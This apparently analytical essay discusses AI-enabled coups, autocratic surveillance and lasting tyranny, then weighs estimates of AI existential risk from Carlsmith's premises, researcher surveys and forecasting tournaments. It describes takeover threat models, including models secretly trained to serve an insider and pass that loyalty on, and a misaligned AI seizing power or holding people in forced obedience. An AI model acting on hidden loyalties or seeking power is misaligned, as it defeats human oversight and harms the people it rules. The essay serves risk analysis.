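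Greater capability could make AI more likely to destroy people. Brennan-Marquez argues that it would not change the odds, because the abilities that make it easier to destroy people also make it easier to avoid or cooperate with them, but these effects need not be equal. If destroying people takes an afternoon's work instead of a ruinous war, while leaving them alone still means giving up the land they live on, destruction becomes more attractive. Better technology also makes cooperation less valuable, just as people might care much less about bees if they had cheap mechanical pollinators.

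Most species never compete with people, so counting relationships between species is a poor guide to the risk. Species that have competed with people have usually lost. Wild mammals now make up only about 4% of the combined weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can be destructive, as it has been in the rainforests, and that an AI determined to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would doom civilisation.

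The essay also accepts that an AI might "farm" people in case they proved useful, and compares this to the comfortable life of a Bengal cat. Chickens are a more typical example of farmed animals. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, and their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Whether or not the people were comfortable, an AI that farmed them would be imposing lasting forced obedience without needing any work from them.

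### Rulers who no longer need helpers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he had not done so. Enough members got inside to vote against martial law within three hours, and Yoon backed down before dawn. If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed every order instead of soldiers, they would have dragged the members out.

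Even dictators rely on other people to carry out their orders, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If AI systems loyal to a ruler could do the work of soldiers and officials, that check on the ruler's power would disappear. This would happen faster than under gradual disempowerment, and deliberately. Automated forces also create a new way to seize power, because an attacker who hacks an army's weapons can turn them on their owner rather than just destroy them. Insiders could do the same by hiding instructions in the software.

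Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with systems that follow the leader's orders instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them covertly. Governments adopt it, and it passes its loyalty on to the later models it helps to build.
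- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it before others can catch up.

Because none of these requires a misaligned AI, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier.

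Amodei (2026) discusses AI-run autocracy in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay is about AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei expects autocracies to use such systems for mass surveillance, swarms of autonomous weapons, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice. A handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

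The number of copies matters most for surveillance. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, plus a larger number of part-time informers. At that rate a country of 300 million would need about 1.7 million full-time staff, and somebody would have to pay them, watch them and keep them loyal. A few million copies of a fast model could read everyone's messages without ever sympathising with what they read.

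### What AI surveillance and weapons do now

Governments already use AI to watch people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help proposing a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs and others the authorities considered high-risk.

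Democracies are building similar tools. The Decoder notes that US immigration officers use Palantir software to track down migrants, and that Palantir is also one of the partners supplying Anthropic's model Claude to the government on classified networks. Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and propaganda completely illegitimate, but thinks democracies may use the same tools against autocracies abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei cites China's surveillance state to justify helping to arm the United States, while conceding that the Chinese themselves are most likely to suffer from that surveillance.

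Weapons are further from replacing people. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but people operated the machines remotely and had to repair, arm and transport them. For now, a commander using these systems has fewer soldiers to persuade, but still needs some.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research suggesting that modern authoritarian governments last by combining subtle manipulation with early, targeted repression. For that purpose, software that identifies the organisers of a protest before it happens may be more useful than an army of robots. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can strengthen governments that already repress people, but much less that it can bring down a healthy democracy or keep a regime in power when its own officials turn against it.

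### How long a tyranny could last

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on lasting totalitarianism for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In a 2005 summary on Econlib, he wrote that the worst regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell after less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan concluded that a regime's survival depended mainly on succession, and that the main technological danger was anything that made succession easier.

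Suppose, for illustration, that a regime changes leader every 20 years, and each change has a 10% chance of ending or softening it. Over a thousand years it would face 50 changes and have about a 0.5% chance of surviving them all unsoftened. A regime that never had to change leader would not face this risk.

Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that AI could help a totalitarian regime last longer by preserving its ideology and aims in a system that outlives its founder. AI could also help the regime defeat foreign rivals and find dissidents, both of which have limited how long such regimes last. Clare still thinks it unlikely that one totalitarian power would come to dominate the world.

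An immortal AI deputy would be difficult to arrange, because the regime would have to keep replacing old models with better ones or fall behind its rivals. Each replacement would be a kind of succession, and the AI's aims could drift from one generation to the next unless developers learn to give an AI exactly the aims they intend. The dictator's project therefore depends on solving the alignment problem, and a dictator who wrongly believed it was solved might hand the country to the AI. One reader of the work on AI-enabled coups argued that the coup itself carries the same risk. Its leader would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it, so any misaligned system would have an excellent chance to seize power for itself.

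Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, as he recalled on Econlib in 2008. He called this a guess, and he made it long before modern AI.

### Rivals, insiders and machines that refuse

Foreign rivals have been one of the main limits on tyranny. Caplan argued that a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries or fall dangerously behind them, and that what they learn tends to weaken their faith in the system. With AI to make its discoveries, a state might not need to expose anyone to foreign ideas. But its rivals would have AI too, so unless one country got far ahead, a permanent tyranny would probably be confined to one country, though it would be terrible for the people there.

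Caplan thought that movement towards world government was the great political danger, since it would leave no free country for comparison. He warned that people who wanted a world government to prevent global catastrophes could bring about something worse. This is a serious objection to giving one body control of all advanced AI, but a weaker one to treaties between independent states, such as the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs worldwide without giving anyone an army.

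Insiders are another check on rulers, who need the people who hold the weapons but also fear them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI changes this problem without removing it. A state that runs on AI becomes more capable, but its ruler comes to depend on the systems and the companies that provide them. Engineers and data-centre operators could then hold the position that generals hold now. They might offer some restraint, though a few hundred engineers would be easier to bribe or frighten than half a million soldiers. Sienicki and Sienicki add that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why elections, courts and revolts would all fail to correct the concentration of power.

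The most promising new check would be AI that refuses unlawful orders, as the South Korean commander did. This is technically plausible, since developers already train models to refuse some requests. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard a government may push for fewer limits. Would-be autocrats also tend to keep up an appearance of legality. Yoon's decree cited the constitution, and to refuse it, a model would have had to decide within minutes that the president's order was invalid. A model could also judge wrongly, and an army that decides for itself when to obey is close to what people fear from misaligned AI. Requiring several independent officials to approve before armed systems can act seems safer than relying on the machines' judgement alone.

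### Which kind is likelier, and when

Forced obedience is much the more plausible of the two kinds of enslavement. It requires only a ruler who wants to stay in power, not superintelligence, a hostile machine or a use for anyone's labour, and such rulers have always been common. AI is already making repression easier in states that practise it, and this will probably get worse over the next few years. Rule without human soldiers and officials is further off, since it needs reliable machines for many kinds of physical work. If AI progress continues at its present speed, some government could plausibly attempt it within a decade or two. A regime that covered the world and could never fall is much less likely, because it would also have to defeat or absorb every rival.

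A misaligned AI that took over and spared people would probably also force them to obey. Soares argues that it would want to stop people from building a competitor. That would give it a reason to control them indefinitely, even if it had no use for their work.

Coerced labour is most likely to grow while AI can direct and monitor workers but robots can't yet replace them. That period has arguably begun and could last years or decades, depending on how quickly robots improve. The victims would mostly be people already vulnerable to coercion, such as undocumented migrants, prisoners and conscripts, and their captors would be human. The least plausible scenario is a superintelligence enslaving people en masse for their labour, since an AI powerful enough to do that would soon have easier ways to get the work done.

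## What the probability estimates are worth

Words such as "plausible" and "unlikely" can hide large disagreements. In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon permanently lose control of AI, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. One reader could take that to mean 2% and another 40%. Giving numbers exposes the disagreement, but the numbers can look more precise than the thinking behind them.

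### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

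| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
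| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The final estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. If the third and fifth premises each rose from 40% to 60%, the result would be 11.6%. If each fell to 20%, it would be 1.3%. Two sensible people could easily disagree that much about how hard alignment is and whether the world could regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster, and their final estimates would differ ninefold. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

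Some critics think this method makes disaster look too unlikely, partly because people forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating each premise. People also rarely give any premise a probability of 99%, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Some routes to disaster also don't require all six premises. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody would have chosen to use. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. The figure excludes harm done by people using obedient AI.

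The opposite criticism is that using fewer premises can make disaster look too likely. Someone who guesses 10% may be relying on the same six steps without examining them. Carlsmith also suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, often in ways nobody thought to discuss. He regrouped the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

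Multiplication can also make disaster look very likely. Suppose someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each a 70% chance. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of survival. This calculation assumes that survival requires all six, just as multiplying the conditions for disaster assumes that disaster requires every one of them. The real situation is probably somewhere in between.

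### Asking researchers and forecasters

Katja Grace, whose doubts about the case for AI risk came up earlier, also leads the largest series of surveys that ask researchers for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some of them gave very high figures.

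The same survey can produce different headline figures depending on the wording. Grey and Segerie cite a mean estimate of 14.4% for the probability of extinction within 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

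Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed its questions and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If people who reject the framing decline, the results leave out some of the strongest sceptics. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, replies in its *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

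In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) made forecasts, debated in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. It isn't obvious which group to believe, because the experts knew more about the subject but the superforecasters had better forecasting records.

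### What 272 experts thought about competition

The largest recent panel considered a much shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and for each one they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

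If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. The next table compares that with a scenario in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions:

| Source of catastrophe | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
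| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition tied for the highest average severity of all 24 risks. The experts had in mind a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, so the rating supports the incentive argument. But they also thought ordinary precautions would more than halve the danger, which counts against the view that nothing can restrain a race. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger risks had more room to fall. That can't fully explain the drop, because the figure for competition fell about as far as the figure for dangerous capabilities, which started higher. But the experts may have imagined quite different precautions, since the researchers deliberately kept the description brief.

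These percentages estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which could fall far short of extinction. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so a single AI disaster on that scale would count. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires damage equal to about six Katrinas, and he gave only a 40% chance that harm on that scale would grow into permanent disempowerment. The persuasion tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters using stricter definitions like this put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%. Adding up the percentages for the 24 risks would not give the total risk, because one disaster could belong under several of them.

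### A top worry is not a probability

Only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry in a survey that Nature covered in April 2026. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed the researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Another 4% worried most about alignment and control, which the survey team counted separately from existential risk.

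The two results don't conflict, so they don't show that researchers had stopped believing the 5% figure from 2023. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious misinformation at 90%, every one of them might name misinformation, not extinction, as their top worry. A researcher who put extinction at only 1% might still worry about it most, because it would be so much worse than anything else. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team says that the value of the answers did not lie in their predictive power.

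Another result from the same survey is better evidence that researchers do not widely expect doom. About 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Few people who expected AI to kill everyone would say the benefits balanced the risks, though someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% might.

These answers also date from before AI agents broke into other companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a view about policy, and someone could hold it because of unemployment or cybercrime while thinking extinction very unlikely.

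### How good the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2070, but many forecasts about AI's abilities can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. On a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and the best model scored 53% a year early. Even these forecasts were more optimistic about AI than most.

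The largest error was about new mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd found that AI researchers underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public did. When the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months. This is a good reason to take insiders seriously when they predict what AI will soon be able to do.

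The record is more mixed than Todd's title suggests. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points. Although AI's abilities grew faster than almost anyone expected, Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

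### What a good record on capabilities proves

If the optimists about AI's abilities were completely right, and Carlsmith's first two premises were therefore certain, his original estimate would rise from 5% to 9.9%. That increase matters, but the rest of the calculation depends on how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures. Predicting test scores correctly doesn't show that someone is good at judging either. Faster progress could also raise those probabilities by leaving less time for safety research, but that needs a separate argument.

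The persuasion tournament's organisers checked its early forecasts in 2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts did not hold noticeably different views about extinction. Accuracy so far therefore does little to help choose between extinction estimates of 3% and 0.4%.

Waiting won't do much to show which estimates are right either. Nobody would be left to compare them after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower ones. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance in the next decade and another gives it 1%. They give survival 90% and 99%, so if humanity survives the decade, the evidence favours the second estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

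Forecasts of smaller events would be more useful. People could predict how many times AI agents will break into outside companies next year, how much damage the break-ins will do, and how long the agents' developers will take to notice. Comparing these forecasts with what happens would test the judgements behind Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises while there was still time to learn from the results.

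### Who gives the estimates

Most people ignore surveys, so those who answer may not be representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers, of whom 7.6% started the survey, and they analysed answers from 4.3%. Saeri and colleagues let some experts nominate themselves, and concede that people who volunteer to assess AI risk may be unusually worried about it. In an extreme case, the audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the researchers in Grace's survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to who chose to attend.

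An invented example shows how much uneven response rates could matter. Suppose a tenth of all researchers put the risk at 30% and the rest put it at 2%, so the true mean is 4.8%. If the worried tenth are three times as likely to respond, they make up a quarter of the answers and the mean rises to 9%, while the median stays at 2%. Medians are therefore safer when few people respond, although they hide how worried the minority is.

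The people who have studied the risk most closely are also self-selected. Carlsmith says he mostly discusses it with friends and colleagues, who chose this work because they were already worried. He tried to allow for their influence but found it hard. The opposite selection probably happens among people who build AI, since those who think it is very likely to kill everyone may refuse to help.

Financial interest could raise or lower an insider's estimate. Amodei has given a 10–25% chance that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Talk of AI that powerful may attract investors, as several sceptics argue, but someone who owns shares in an AI company also has a motive to believe that the danger is low enough to justify continuing. The same applies to Hubinger's estimate. Since nobody knows which effect is stronger, it would be a mistake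 to lower every insider's figure.

More fundamentally, there are no past cases to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using craters and the objects they track, but no society has built a superintelligence. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about what would happen if AI systems kept designing better ones. This helps explain why the personal estimates that Grey and Segerie list range from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for permanent disempowerment, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap of about ten thousand times.

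The surveys are good evidence that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible. They are poor evidence for choosing between 2% and 20%.

### The outcomes that few people have estimated

Nearly all these figures concern extinction, permanent disempowerment or both together. Grace's question combines them, so one researcher who answers 5% may be thinking of everyone dying, while another is thinking of people living comfortably without any power. Carlsmith's fifth premise also covers a range of outcomes, in which people are dead, enslaved or merely powerless.

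The closest estimate for resource extraction is the Delphi panel's 12% chance of environmental catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. One expert mentioned the energy and resources that data centres use. But $100 billion of environmental damage is very different from an economy that takes the land and power people need to live.

The panel's closest figure for lasting forced obedience is its 18% for centralisation of power. The scale gives authoritarian lock-in as an example of a catastrophe, but the experts were also rating the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could cause enormous losses without a tyrant. Caplan's guess of 5% is for a lasting world tyranny, which is closer to forced obedience. None of these surveys asked about coerced labour.

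Researchers could easily ask about these outcomes separately. They could ask how likely it is that, by 2050, AI's demand for land and energy will have left a tenth of the world's people unable to afford food or electricity. They could also ask how likely it is that, by then, a government will have replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines and stopped holding free elections, or that more people will be in forced labour than the 27.6 million the International Labour Organization estimated for 2021. The answers would have many of the same biases, but people could check them within their lifetimes.
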